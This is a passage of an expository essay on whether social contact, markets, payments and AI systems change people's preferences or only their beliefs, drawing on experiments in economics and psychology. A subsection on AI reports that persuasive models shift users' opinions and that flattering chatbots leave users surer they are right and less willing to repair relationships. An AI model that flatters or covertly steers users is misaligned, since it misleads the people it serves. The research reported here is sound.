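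All these figures measure general attitudes, but a market depends on what people will pay for particular things. The tenant who lives next to the piano could stay just as patient and just as willing to take risks for decades, even if the amount they would pay for quiet fell sharply within months.

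## Whether meeting a behaviour changes preferences or only beliefs

Panel studies show how much people change over the years, but they show little about how people influence one another, because people largely choose their own company. A generous person with generous friends may have become generous because of them, or may have sought out friends like herself. Preferences and behaviour can shape each other only if people do influence one another and that influence changes what they want.

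Suppose a woman joins an office where colleagues cover each other's shifts, and within months she is covering shifts too. She may have come to care more about her colleagues, or she may only have learned that people there return favours.

To tell whether meeting a behaviour changed people's preferences or only their beliefs, researchers should control who meets it, preferably by random assignment. They should then observe a private choice that affects only strangers, who can't return a favour. The usual choice is the dictator game, in which a person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. Researchers should also measure what people expect of others, because even in this game a person may give more to a stranger she thinks would have been generous to her.

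### Fifty rounds of cooperation or defection

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand came close to this design. At Harvard in 2012, they had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Players earned 4 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned more than 4 and the cooperator earned nothing.

In one version, a player earned 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, and each pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another round together. A defector gained 1 point at once, but lost 3 points in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating. With an average of seven more rounds, the expected loss was 21 points. In the other version, a player earned 6 points for exploiting a cooperator, and the chance of another round was only one in eight. A defector then gained 2 points at once and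 had an expected loss of about 0.4 points if the partner stopped cooperating. Most players cooperated in the first version and learned to defect in the second.

Everyone then played one-off games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative version gave away 22.7 per cent of their money, and people from the other version gave 9.5 per cent. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting payments so that cooperators did not reach this stage with more money, and they found no clear difference in mood.

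Beliefs changed as well. In a later trust game, a player could hand 50 points to a partner, who received three times as much and could return some. People from the cooperative version expected to get 48 points back on average, and the others expected 33. A dictator gets nothing back, but these dictators knew that their recipients had also played the earlier rounds, and may have judged the recipients' characters on that basis.

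Peysakhovich and Rand answered this in two ways. In the trust game, people decided how much to return knowing that the decision would count only if their partner had trusted them, so they had less need to guess what the partner was like. The gap between the groups was still about as large as in the dictator game, with one group returning 33.7 per cent and the other 22.1 per cent. The researchers also repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had played no earlier rounds. People gave 27.4 per cent after the cooperative version and 16.5 per cent after the other.

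This is good evidence that the change went beyond expectations about partners, but weaker evidence that people's considered preferences changed. Peysakhovich and Rand count a person's internalised idea of appropriate behaviour as part of their preferences, and 50 rounds of play may only have taught people what behaviour is appropriate in such experiments. The effect was clear among people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, but not among the 31 who resisted every tempting wrong answer. Peysakhovich and Rand infer that the games created habits, which some people override when they stop to think.

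Later experiments support part of the result. In a second experiment in *Habits of Virtue*, people from the cooperative version were more willing to pay to punish a stranger's selfishness. In *From good institutions to good norms*, people who had played a group game with a central punishing authority gave more in a dictator game than people who had played without the authority, but the authority had no direct effect on how much they later punished others.

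Researchers at Northwestern University had 168 people play 25 rounds with a high chance of meeting again and 25 with a low chance, in either order. Afterwards, those who ended with the high chance gave 19.0 per cent and those who ended with the low chance gave 19.6, down from about 25 per cent in both groups before the games. If generosity simply followed the latest experience, those who ended with the high chance should have given more. Both groups had played the same mixture of rounds by then, so the result does not contradict *Habits of Virtue*, but it suggests that a further 25 rounds can cancel any effect of the first 25.

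The evidence that much slighter exposures affect behaviour is weaker. Aaron Kay and Lee Ross reported in 2003 that priming people with the idea of cooperation or competition influenced their choices in a prisoner's dilemma. *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a close replication with greater statistical power, which did not reproduce their findings.

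### Measuring preferences and expectations separately

Dictator games are designed to make expectations irrelevant, whereas Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) measured expectations in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*. Groups of four played two identical games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, every member had 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Each contributed point therefore left its contributor half a point worse off and gave each of the other three half a point. In some groups, one of the games had a rule that anyone who contributed less than a minimum lost all their income from that game for the round.

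The rule raised contributions in the game where it applied, and raised them in the other game by 30 to 40 per cent as much. After the 20 rounds, with no rule in force, participants played once more with their own group and once with strangers. Engl and colleagues asked participants what they expected others to contribute, and also measured how willing they were to cooperate if others did. Researchers usually measure this willingness with a schedule, in which a person lists how much she would contribute if the others gave nothing, if they gave one point each, and so on. A person who only expects more of others has no reason to change her schedule, because each entry is already tied to a given contribution by the others.

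An invented example shows how such data can separate a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. Before meeting the rule, a man expects others to give 10 points and contributes half of that, or 5. Afterwards he expects 14 and contributes 60 per cent of that, or 8.4.

| | Expects others to give 10 | Expects others to give 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes 50% of that | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Contributes 60% of that | 6.0 | 8.4 |

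The change in his expectations alone would have added 2 points, and the change in his schedule alone would have added 1. The remaining 0.4 comes from the two changes combined. A researcher who saw only his contributions might attribute all 3.4 points to a new taste for cooperation.

In the experiment, people who had lived under the rule expected others to give more and were more willing to cooperate, even when they played with strangers. Exposure to enforced cooperation therefore changed more than beliefs about how much others would give. However, a schedule cannot exclude the effect of every belief, because someone who has come to think that matching others is proper will also fill it in differently.

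### Classmates, fishing crews and mentors

An hour in a laboratory is a poor way to study the effects of years of contact. In 2007 the government of Delhi began requiring most of the city's elite private schools to reserve a fifth of their new places for poor children, free of charge. Older year groups stayed entirely wealthy, a few schools complied a year late, and a few were exempt. Rao (2018), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, used these differences to compare wealthy pupils with and without poor classmates, in a sample of more than 2,300 pupils at 17 schools.

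Having poor classmates raised the share of wealthy pupils who gave up two weekend afternoons to volunteer for a charity by 13 percentage points, from 24 per cent. Rao also gave pupils 10 rupees to divide with an anonymous child at another school. Those with poor classmates gave away 12 percentage points more of the money when the child was poor, and 5 points more when the child was wealthy.

The increase in giving to wealthy recipients rules out a simple explanation based on beliefs. Pupils who sit beside poor children may learn how much a few rupees mean to them and so give more to the poor, but this would not make them give more to the rich. Teachers might also have talked more about inequality in mixed classes, but Rao could check for this by comparing pupils within the same class. Ten of the schools formed study groups by the alphabetical order of first names, so a pupil's name influenced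 whether they worked with a poor child. Having a poor study partner raised giving to poor strangers by about 11 points and to wealthy strangers by about 9, relative to classmates.

The poor pupils gave less than their wealthy classmates to both kinds of recipient, so the wealthy pupils were not copying anyone's generosity. Their sense of fairness seems to have changed through close contact with poor children. This supports the claim that experience forms preferences, but not the narrower claim that people pick up the behaviour they see.

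Rao also tested whether wealthy pupils would accept a poor teammate. At a sports meeting, pupils watched pairs of children sprint, heard their times and chose one of each pair as a partner for a relay race with a cash prize. They knew they would have to spend two hours with the partner afterwards. Having poor classmates made wealthy pupils 12 percentage points less likely to pick a slower rich child over a faster poor one. Rao estimates that wealthy pupils would on average have given up 35 rupees to avoid a poor teammate, and that this contact cut the amount to 2.6 rupees.

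The announced times meant that pupils did not have to guess who was faster. But those with poor classmates may have learned that poor children are good company. If so, the 35 rupees fell because the pupils' beliefs changed, just as the tenant's price for quiet would fall if the tenant learned that the piano stops at nine. The pupils at the meeting also came from just one school with poor children and one without, so other differences between the schools may have affected the result.

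In *Ode to the sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) studied a much longer exposure. On one stretch of the Brazilian coast, men fish in crews of two to eight because the waves and heavy nets make fishing alone dangerous and inefficient. On a lake about 50 kilometres away, the boats hold one person. The researchers had 321 people who fished for a living play games for sums that averaged more than two days' income. Those from the sea were more trusting and offered strangers fairer splits. In the choice where expectations mattered least, they gave 45.7 per cent of their money to an orphanage outside their community, while those from the lake gave 38.3 per cent.

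Nobody had assigned the fishermen to the sea or the lake, so cooperative people might have ended up in the sea crews. But Gneezy and colleagues met no one who had moved between the two settings, and excluding fishermen who had moved to their village after taking up fishing hardly changed the results. Among women who did not fish, those from the sea villages gave 24.1 per cent to charity and those from the lake villages gave 27.0 per cent. Whatever made the sea crews generous had apparently neither affected everyone in their villages nor spread from the crews to the women around them, which suggests that taking part in a crew matters more than living alongside one. However, the study tested only 54 women, so it could easily have missed a gap as large as the one between the two groups of fishermen.

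The strongest evidence on how long a change lasts comes from a study of children. For *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) recruited 590 disadvantaged families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged about seven to nine, and randomly chose 212 of the children to be offered a volunteer mentor. Mentors, most of them students, spent an afternoon a week with the child cooking, visiting a museum or talking. Mentored children had an average of 23 meetings over nine months.

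Afterwards, children whose families had received the offer scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a measure of concern for other people. Two years later they were still 0.22 higher. These averages include the quarter of children who never got a mentor. For those who did, the initial gain was about 0.40.

The score combines how much children shared in dictator games, how far they said they trusted other people, and how helpful their mothers rated them. In the games, children shared tokens that they could exchange for toys. Trust is largely a belief about others, so only the sharing comes close to measuring a preference. Sharing and trust both increased, while the mothers' ratings showed no clear change. The two-year figure is for the combined score, so it does not show how much of the lasting gain was in generosity.

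Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the initial effect to the mentors' own concern for others, which was much higher than the mothers', and another 20 per cent to more time in close conversation and play. These estimates assume that nothing else about mentoring changed along with these two factors. Mentoring did not affect children's patience or their willingness to take risks. The researchers point out that mentors and mothers barely differed in either, so a child who became more like the mentor would have changed little. But it may also be that a mentor cannot change those preferences.

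### Seeing someone choose

A mentor does more than set an example. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to isolate the effect of watching someone else choose. They disagree about whether seeing an action makes observers value the action itself more or only makes them believe it will probably be rewarded.

An observer is shown two buttons, one of which pays out more often. She doesn't know which, so she gives each a value of 0.5. Then she sees someone press the left one.

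If she is drawing an inference, her response depends on what she thinks the other person knows. If she believes that this person picks the better button 80 per cent of the time, she now puts the chance that the left button is better at 80 per cent. If she then learns that the person tossed a coin, her estimate returns to 50 per cent.

In the rival model, seeing the other person press the left button works like a small reward. Each time she sees it, the value she gives the left button moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, as a viewer's taste moves towards each video under the familiarity rule of Curmei and colleagues. If the fraction is a fifth, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one press and 0.68 after two, even if the other person chose the button by tossing a coin each time.

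In 2020 Anis Najar and colleagues tested models of both kinds on the choices of people who were learning which symbols paid best while watching another player. The model in which observed actions gain value explained those choices best. But people imitated skilled players and not unskilled ones, which the simple rule above does not predict, so the researchers had to let the strength of imitation vary. The result also does not show that tastes spread by observation, because the symbols were worth only the money they brought. A higher "value" was still an estimate of winnings, even if people had reached it by a shortcut.

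Attitudes to risk and waiting allow a cleaner test, because experimenters can show people all the odds, sums and dates, so that they have nothing to infer about the payoffs. In 2016, Shinsuke Suzuki and colleagues reported that after people observed another person's choices about gambles, their own choices moved towards that person's appetite for risk. Mona Garvert and colleagues had found a similar shift in patience in 2015, after people learned how someone else chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. These results are hard to explain by beliefs about payoffs, although the observers may have taken the other person's choices as a hint about what was sensible, and the shifts may not outlast the experiments.

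People can also copy a choice without coming to like it. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, had 174 students choose between pairs of paintings and between answers to knowledge questions. They worked out which painting a student would prefer from the student's choices between each of the two and other paintings, then showed the student what five other people had picked. In their model, the odds that the student picks painting B over painting A are

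e^(−d) × (share choosing B / share choosing A)^f,

where d is how much more the student likes A, f is how strongly the student follows others, and the shares are the student's estimates for people in general.

Suppose d is 0.5 and f is 0.5. A student who expects people to be evenly split picks B 38 per cent of the time. Now suppose all five others pick B. A student who had no idea beforehand how people would split would estimate that six sevenths of people pick B, and would pick B 60 per cent of the time, even though the student's liking for A, measured by d, has not changed.

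Dvorak and Fischbacher found that students' own preferences mattered most when they chose paintings, while other people's choices determined their answers to questions. They also told some students that an outsider would see the group's choices and either take 10 euros from one member or give 10 euros to one. Students followed the majority more when they expected a punishment and less when they expected a reward, so some of the copying was evidently meant to avoid punishment. To find out whether seeing others' choices had also changed the students' own preferences, the researchers would have to ask the same students to choose again later, alone and unobserved.

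### Writing and talking with AI

Experiments with AI systems have mostly measured people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites three of them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, some with a language model that suggested text on one side of the question. In a survey afterwards, the views of those who wrote with the model had shifted towards its side. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other public issues, and warning people about the bias did not prevent them.

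The other two experiments used conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and education. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with an AI system. Belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

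Costello's effect lasted the longest, and it is a change of belief by design, since whether a conspiracy happened is a question of fact. Opinions on public issues are harder to classify. A woman who has just written in favour of social media may now think that it helps people keep in touch, and so approve of it more, while caring about friendship as much as before. None of these experiments followed the change of opinion with a private choice that required the participant to give something up. They also used models that are now several generations old, so today's systems may be more persuasive.

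Agreeable chatbots may instead make people more attached to what they already want. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts with others, including real ones from participants' own lives. Participants advised by a model that tended to side with them became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less flattering model. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Their stronger belief that they were right could explain why they were less willing to repair the relationship, without any change in their preferences. The researchers measured what people said they would do, straight after the exchange.

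People's behaviour can also change around AI systems. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which software agents in a network encouraged particular pairs of people to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the network. But people's preferences may not have changed, because anyone who expects more cooperation from their partners has reason to cooperate more, whatever their preferences.

Nobody has yet measured how strongly personal assistants pull users towards their past values, which is the quantity that matters most for long-term use. Tomašev and colleagues simulated people whose assistants each keep a running estimate of their user's values and, at every step, move the user some fraction of the way towards it. Because the estimate lags behind, the assistant keeps the user's values close to what they used to be. The researchers chose the strength of the pull for their simulations.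 Persuasion experiments cannot measure it, because they look for movement towards an AI system's opinion, whereas this influence would show up as people changing less than they otherwise would. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign assistants to people for months, then take the assistants away and watch what people choose.

### How large the change is, and how long it lasts

The generosity studies are the most informative about preferences, because most of them include a private gift to a stranger. The table shows how much more people gave after exposure, as a percentage of the money they had to divide, except for the mentoring study, which used a combined score.

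| Exposure | Who decided who met it | Extra giving | Main doubt | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative games, online (Peysakhovich and Rand) | Experimenters | 11 points | People may have learned what is normal in such games | Same session |
| Poor classmates (Rao) | A change in policy | 5 points to rich strangers, 12 to poor ones | Schools were not chosen by lot | While still classmates |
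| Fishing in crews (Gneezy and colleagues) | Local conditions | 7 points | Villages may differ in other ways | While still fishing |
| A mentor (Kosse and colleagues) | A lottery | 0.27 standard deviations | The score includes trust | Soon after, and two years later |

The online games best rule out beliefs about the recipient as an explanation, and the mentoring study best shows that a change can last, but no study does both. Together, they make it likely that experience changes how much people want to share, not only what they expect from others. Changes of 5 to 12 points are large for people who would otherwise give away between a sixth and two fifths of the money.

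They are also compatible with the high stability found in panel studies, which measure stability with correlations and so don't detect a change that affects everyone equally. Those studies mostly follow adults in ordinary years, whereas the clearest lasting effect here is in children who gained an unusually attentive companion.

The mentoring study allows a rough estimate of how quickly such an effect fades. The estimated effect fell from 0.27 to 0.22 in two years, or by about a tenth each year. At that rate, half of it would remain after six or seven years. This is very uncertain, because the two figures are so close that the effect may not have faded at all. No comparable figure exists for adults. Dictators in the laboratory made their choices within the hour, and the pupils in Delhi and the crews in Brazil were still living with whatever had changed them when they were studied.

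## What happens to markets when trading changes what people want

Economists' best-known argument for markets is the first welfare theorem. It covers a market in which everyone faces the same prices, nobody is big enough to influence them, and everything people care about has a price. If supply equals demand for every good in such a market, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other way of sharing out the goods would make someone better off, by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off.

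The proof is short when the goods already exist and people only exchange them. Suppose there is a way to rearrange the goods that some people prefer and nobody likes less. Anyone who prefers their new goods could not have afforded them at the market prices, or they would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as what they bought, because otherwise they could have bought something just as good and had money left to buy more. The rearranged goods would therefore cost more in total than the goods people already have. But they are the same goods at the same prices, so no such rearrangement can exist.

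This proof uses what people would have bought to infer what makes them better off. That works only if we judge the result by the same preference ranking that guided their purchases. If trading changes the ranking, purchases that satisfied the old one may not satisfy the new one. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden says that economists' usual case for markets assumes that people act on coherent and stable preferences.

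### The piano bargain

Suppose that giving up the evening practice would cost the neighbour 12 pounds a month. In January the tenant values quiet at 20 pounds a month, so a deal would leave them 8 pounds a month better off in total. If the tenant paid 16 pounds, each would gain 4 pounds. By the usual reasoning, they should make the deal.

But perhaps each holds out for a better price, and the practising continues. By July the tenant values quiet at only 5 pounds. Stopping the playing would now lose 7 pounds a month, so a deal to stop it should not happen. Suppose also that if the playing had stopped in January, the tenant would never have got used to it and would still value quiet at 20 pounds.

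| What happens in January | Tenant's valuation of quiet in July | Neighbour's cost of stopping | Better outcome by July's valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The playing stops | £20 | £12 | Quiet, by £8 |
| The playing continues | £5 | £12 | Playing, by £7 |

Each outcome is efficient when judged by the preferences it produces. A market often has many efficient outcomes, but in a simple bargain like this one they normally differ only in who ends up with the money. Here they differ in whether anyone plays the piano, and we cannot use efficiency to decide which is better.

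Timing matters much more than it would with fixed valuations. If the tenant's valuation falls by 2.50 pounds a month, it is 12.50 after three months and 10 after four, so the two of them have a little over three months to agree. With fixed valuations, each month of delay would cost them 8 pounds, but they could still make a deal.

The law also matters more when valuations change. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing and people's wealth does not affect their valuations, they will reach the same outcome whoever has the legal right. If the tenant always values quiet at 20 pounds and the neighbour always values playing at 12, the building is quiet either way, because the tenant would buy quiet from a neighbour who had the right to play, and a neighbour without that right would not pay enough to get it. But if bargaining takes half a year and valuations change in the meantime,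 whoever has the legal right keeps it, so the law determines whether the building is quiet.

The same difficulty arises in any market where people pay for one another's behaviour, such as noise, smoke or help with the children. What they will pay depends partly on the behaviour they are used to, so a market designer who collects valuations is also measuring the effect of earlier arrangements. Participants may also have reason to change one another's valuations. Suppose the neighbour must pay the tenant's current valuation in order to play. In January that would cost 20 pounds a month, more than the playing is worth to the neighbour. If the neighbour can first arrange a free six-month trial, it will cost 5 pounds a month. An auction that rewards honest bidding would not prevent this, because the tenant's bid of 5 pounds in July would be honest.

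### Do prices reveal valuations or shape them?

Seeing a price might change how much someone values a thing, just as the neighbour's behaviour changed the tenant's valuation. People usually ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A review cited in *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets* (Isoni, 2011) puts the median ratio across 45 studies at 2.6. In experimental markets, the gap tends to shrink when the same people trade repeatedly, and *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) compares two explanations. One is that people discover preferences they already had, as Plott would expect, because mistakes cost them money. The other is that they move their valuations towards the prices they have seen, which economists call a shaping effect.

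Many early experiments could not distinguish these explanations because of how they set the price. In a second-price selling auction, the person who asks least sells at the second-lowest asking price, which is below what nearly everyone else asked. In a second-price buying auction, the price is above what nearly everyone bid. If people drift towards the price, sellers will ask less and buyers will bid more, and the gap will close even if nobody has learned what the goods are worth to them.

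Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler ran repeated auctions for coffee mugs in groups of ten. In second-price auctions, the gap between what sellers asked and what buyers bid shrank. When the ninth-ranked offer set the price, the gap grew because sellers asked more over time and buyers bid less. If experience only revealed people's true valuations, the gap should have changed in the same direction under both rules.

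Loomes and his co-authors used the middle offer as the price, which removes this bias. They also gave people either a low-value or a high-value lottery and varied which kind most of the group owned, so the market price was higher in some groups than in others. People's valuations moved towards the price they saw.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, ran a larger experiment with 204 students. Each student owned a lottery and said which sums they would accept for it. The highest sum a student refused was their asking price, and the middle asking price in a group of five or seven became the market price. Anyone who had asked less sold at that price. Each auction lasted eight rounds. The lotteries existed only in the laboratory and nobody learned the results until the end, so students could not learn anything about a lottery's quality or resale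 value from its price.

For one lottery, which paid £50 with a 5 per cent chance and £1 otherwise, the researchers first changed the price students expected. Students predicted the price in another group by choosing from a list of ranges. One list began at "£20 or more" and the other at "£1.00–£2.00", though both covered every possible price. The average prediction was £12.11 with the first list and £6.72 with the second. Asking prices also differed between students given different lists, before anyone had seen a price or lost money by asking too much.

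The researchers then tested the effect of prices themselves. They put owners of a poor lottery, worth 3.40 pounds on average, in the same market as owners of a good one, worth 12.60. Nobody could ask less than their lottery's lowest prize or more than its highest, and one student in each group owned a third lottery that paid 7 or 9 pounds, so the middle asking price always fell between 7 and 9 pounds. Most owners of the poor lottery sold every time, however much they overvalued it, so they had no costly mistakes to learn from. Their average asking price still rose from 4.64 pounds to 5.67 over eight rounds. Among students who traded only with other owners of the poor lottery, the average fell from 4.25 pounds to 3.83. Owners of the good lottery lowered their asking prices, though by less.

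Finally, the researchers regrouped the students so that everyone in a market owned the same lottery. A student who asked too high a price could now miss a good sale. The table compares prices over eight rounds in these markets and in the experiment with the lists.

| Lottery | Earlier influence | Average price, round 1 | Average price, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of £50, otherwise £1 | List beginning with high prices | £10.19 | £6.33 |
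| | List beginning with low prices | £6.90 | £4.38 |
| 20% chance of £9, otherwise £2 | Eight rounds of high prices | £5.53 | £4.42 |
| | None | £4.15 | £3.68 |
| 80% chance of £14, otherwise £7 | Eight rounds of low prices | £10.55 | £10.33 |
| | None | £11.46 | £10.93 |

More than half of each gap remained after eight rounds. The evidence for a lasting gap is strongest for the first lottery. For the other two, the final differences were only just statistically significant in one-sided tests.

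Isoni and colleagues suggest that people have preferences of their own, but imprecise ones. Suppose a woman knows only that her lottery is worth between £3.50 and £5 to her. If she asks £6 and the price is £5.50, she has clearly missed a good sale and will ask less next time. If she asks £4.80 and the price is £4.60, she cannot tell whether she has lost anything. Losses can therefore correct a valuation outside her range, but earlier prices may influence a valuation inside it indefinitely. This fits the finding that students lowered inflated asking prices a little as soon as they joined a new group, before they had seen its price.

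Isoni had earlier proposed an explanation in which people's underlying valuations are fixed. People enjoy a good deal and dislike a bad one even more, and they judge a deal by the price they expected. If an owner values a lottery at v and expects a higher price e, the least the owner will accept is

(v + b × e) / (1 + b),

where b is how much it hurts to receive a pound less than expected. With v at 4 pounds, e at 8 and b at 0.5, the answer is 5.33 pounds. When the expected price is below v, the formula is the same except that b measures the pleasure of receiving a pound more than expected. If that is only 0.25, an owner who values a lottery at 12 pounds and expects 8 will accept 11.20. The high expectation raises the first owner's figure by 1.33 pounds, and the low one reduces the second owner's by 0.80. The 2016 experiment found the same asymmetry. On this account people's liking for the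 lottery never changes, but their asking prices still do not show what the lottery alone is worth to them.

Prices can also diverge without any deliberate manipulation. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, randomly assigned 200 people to 32 separate markets and had them state the least they would accept to drink a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Tufano tried to influence some of them with arbitrary starting prices, which had no significant effect. Differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in asking prices in the first round and 57 per cent by the sixth. People in the same market had come to agree, but different markets had settled on different prices. If people had only been discovering how much they disliked vinegar, prices in the different markets should not have diverged.

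### What experienced traders still get wrong

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to the standard view. The economist John List found that the most experienced traders at a sports card market had the smallest gap between what they would pay for an item and what they would accept to sell it. They may have learned this from trading, or people who are less attached to their cards may trade more. List also found that professional card dealers could still value a larger set of cards less than a smaller one.

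Experience does not remove every inconsistency. *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment in which 175 students traded a safe bet and a long shot over six rounds, then chose between them. By the sixth round, market prices no longer showed a statistically detectable gap between buying and selling. But preference reversals were as common as before. In the first round, 49 students asked more for the long shot although they later chose the safe bet, and 10 did the opposite. In the sixth round, the numbers were 42 and 19.

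The experiments that had eliminated reversals made people pay heavily for them, but Loomes and colleagues point out that this rarely happens to ordinary consumers, except in confidence tricks. More trading experience may not eliminate reversals either. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that a moderate amount of trading removed the usual reversal, but further trading produced the opposite one.

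Most of the goods in the shaping experiments were new to the people who traded them. The researchers wanted unfamiliar goods because the price of a familiar product may contain real information about its quality or what it would sell for elsewhere. The results therefore apply best where people have little besides the price to judge by, as with a new type of product or payment for putting up with a new nuisance. A firm launching such a product may gain by starting with a high price and cutting it later, if the high price raises what people are willing to pay.

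### When a change in taste unsettles prices

A shaping effect brings traders' valuations closer together. Other changes in preferences can make a market less stable, as Day showed in *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*. Day's model has two groups, each owning one good, and a dealer with a large stock. The dealer raises a good's price when people want more of it than is available and lowers the price when they want less.

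In an invented version, fishing families have 100 fish to sell or eat each week, and farming families have 100 loaves. Both groups spend half their income on fish. If the price of a fish is p loaves, the fishing families want 50 fish and the farming families want 50/p. Each week the dealer changes the price by

0.025 × (fish wanted − 100).

The market balances at one loaf per fish. If experience changes people's tastes, so that the fishing families tire of fish until they want none and the farming families come to want only fish, total demand for fish at price p becomes 100/p. The market still balances at a price of one, but demand responds twice as strongly to a change in price. If the price is 10 per cent too high, about 9 fish go unsold, where previously 4 or 5 did. The dealer overcorrects because he still follows the old rule.

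| Week | Price with the old tastes | Price with the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.94 |

With the new tastes, the price goes on swinging between about two thirds of a loaf and nearly two loaves. Neither part of this process causes trouble alone. With fixed tastes the price settles, and at fixed prices the tastes would settle. In Day's model the price is stable when

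k × (1 − a)² / b < 2,

where a is the share of income that fishing families spend on fish and b is the share that farming families spend on it. The number k depends on how strongly the dealer reacts and how much of each good there is, and here it is 2.5. The left side is 1.25 with the old tastes and 2.5 with the new ones.

A sensible dealer would notice the swings and make smaller adjustments. In this example, cutting each adjustment by more than a fifth would stop the swings. But Day found that for any speed of adjustment, some quantities of the two goods would produce swings once tastes had changed. Day also found that changing tastes can stabilize a market that would be unstable with fixed tastes. The model has not been matched to any real market, so it shows only that a market that is stable under fixed preferences may not be stable when preferences depend on experience.

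Tastes can fluctuate even at constant prices. In another of Day's models, consuming a good makes a person like it more until it takes up half of their budget, after which consuming more makes them like it less. The share of the budget they spend on it next is

r × share × (1 − share),

where r rises with the square of income. If r is 1.6, the share settles at 37.5 per cent. A rise in income of half would increase r to 3.6, at which point the person's spending would rise and fall irregularly and never settle. Day used a similar model to explain how someone might drink little for long periods and then go on a binge.

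### Payments that weaken or strengthen goodwill

Offering money can also change why people do something. In the early 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling worked in the White House, where Friday meetings often resumed on Saturday morning without complaint. When the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings almost disappeared. Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009) tell this story in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of 51 experimental studies on how payments and fines affect motives such as altruism, fairness and civic duty.

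Economists who design payments and fines usually assume that self-interest and goodwill simply add up. Suppose a woman spends six hours a week on a community garden, two because she enjoys the vegetables and four out of public spirit. The council starts paying volunteers, and each pound of weekly payment would persuade a purely self-interested person to do one more hour. In a simplified version of the model that Bowles and Polanía Reyes use, her hours are

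2 + s + 4 × (1 + p + q × s),

where s is the payment in pounds, p is the effect on her public spirit of being paid at all, and q is the effect of each additional pound. If p and q are zero, a payment of 1 pound brings her to seven hours. If p is −0.5, because payment makes the work feel like a job, she does only five hours for 1 pound and seven for 3 pounds. Someone who saw only that a payment of 3 pounds had raised her hours from six to seven might conclude that her goodwill was intact. But if it had been, she would have worked nine.

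Two of the studies allow separate estimates of p and q. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala asked 192 German students to contribute to a shared project. Without a bonus, the students contributed 37 units on average, while purely self-interested people would have contributed 25. The researchers then offered a bonus to whoever contributed most. Bowles and Polanía Reyes estimate that simply having a bonus removed about a fifth of the extra 12 units, and that each unit of bonus had about a quarter less effect than it would have had on purely self-interested people.

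Juan Camilo Cardenas found a different result among Colombian villagers in a game about using a shared forest. Self-interested players would have taken 8 units each, but the villagers took 4.5 even without a fine. The estimates suggest that having any fine would have cut this to 2.8, while its size made almost no difference. Cardenas thought the fine worked by reminding people that the forest belonged to everyone.

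People also respond to what a payment or fine suggests about the person behind it. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach studied a game in which investors sent money to a partner, who could send some back. Investors could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. The third of investors who chose not to earned 50 per cent more than the rest. When investors demanded most of the gains, the threat reduced what their partners returned by 38 per cent. When they asked for a fairer split, it reduced returns by only 8 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

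Bowles and Polanía Reyes call their conclusion a preference-based version of the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because the policy will change the expectations behind that behaviour. A new payment may likewise change the preferences behind people's behaviour. When the council considers paying gardeners, it has to work out which results it can achieve given how the payment itself affects people's motives. It cannot forecast the effect by measuring the gardeners' goodwill beforehand and adding the response of a self-interested person.

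Most of these experiments show only how people react while a payment or fine is in place. There is less evidence of lasting change. In one experiment, people who had previously been under an incentive scheme contributed 26 per cent less to a common project than people who had never been under one.

If such effects last, they could undermine a market that otherwise works well. Bowles (2011), in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, models a society in which heavier use of markets erodes honesty and concern for others, and people rely more on markets when they cannot count on those qualities. Everyone chooses the cheapest way to do business without considering the effect on other people's values. Suppose a workshop saves 10 pounds by replacing an informal understanding with a strict contract, but the change makes trust slightly rarer, which costs other traders 15 pounds in total. The workshop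 will still make the change. In Bowles's model, limiting the use of markets would therefore raise the society's total income.

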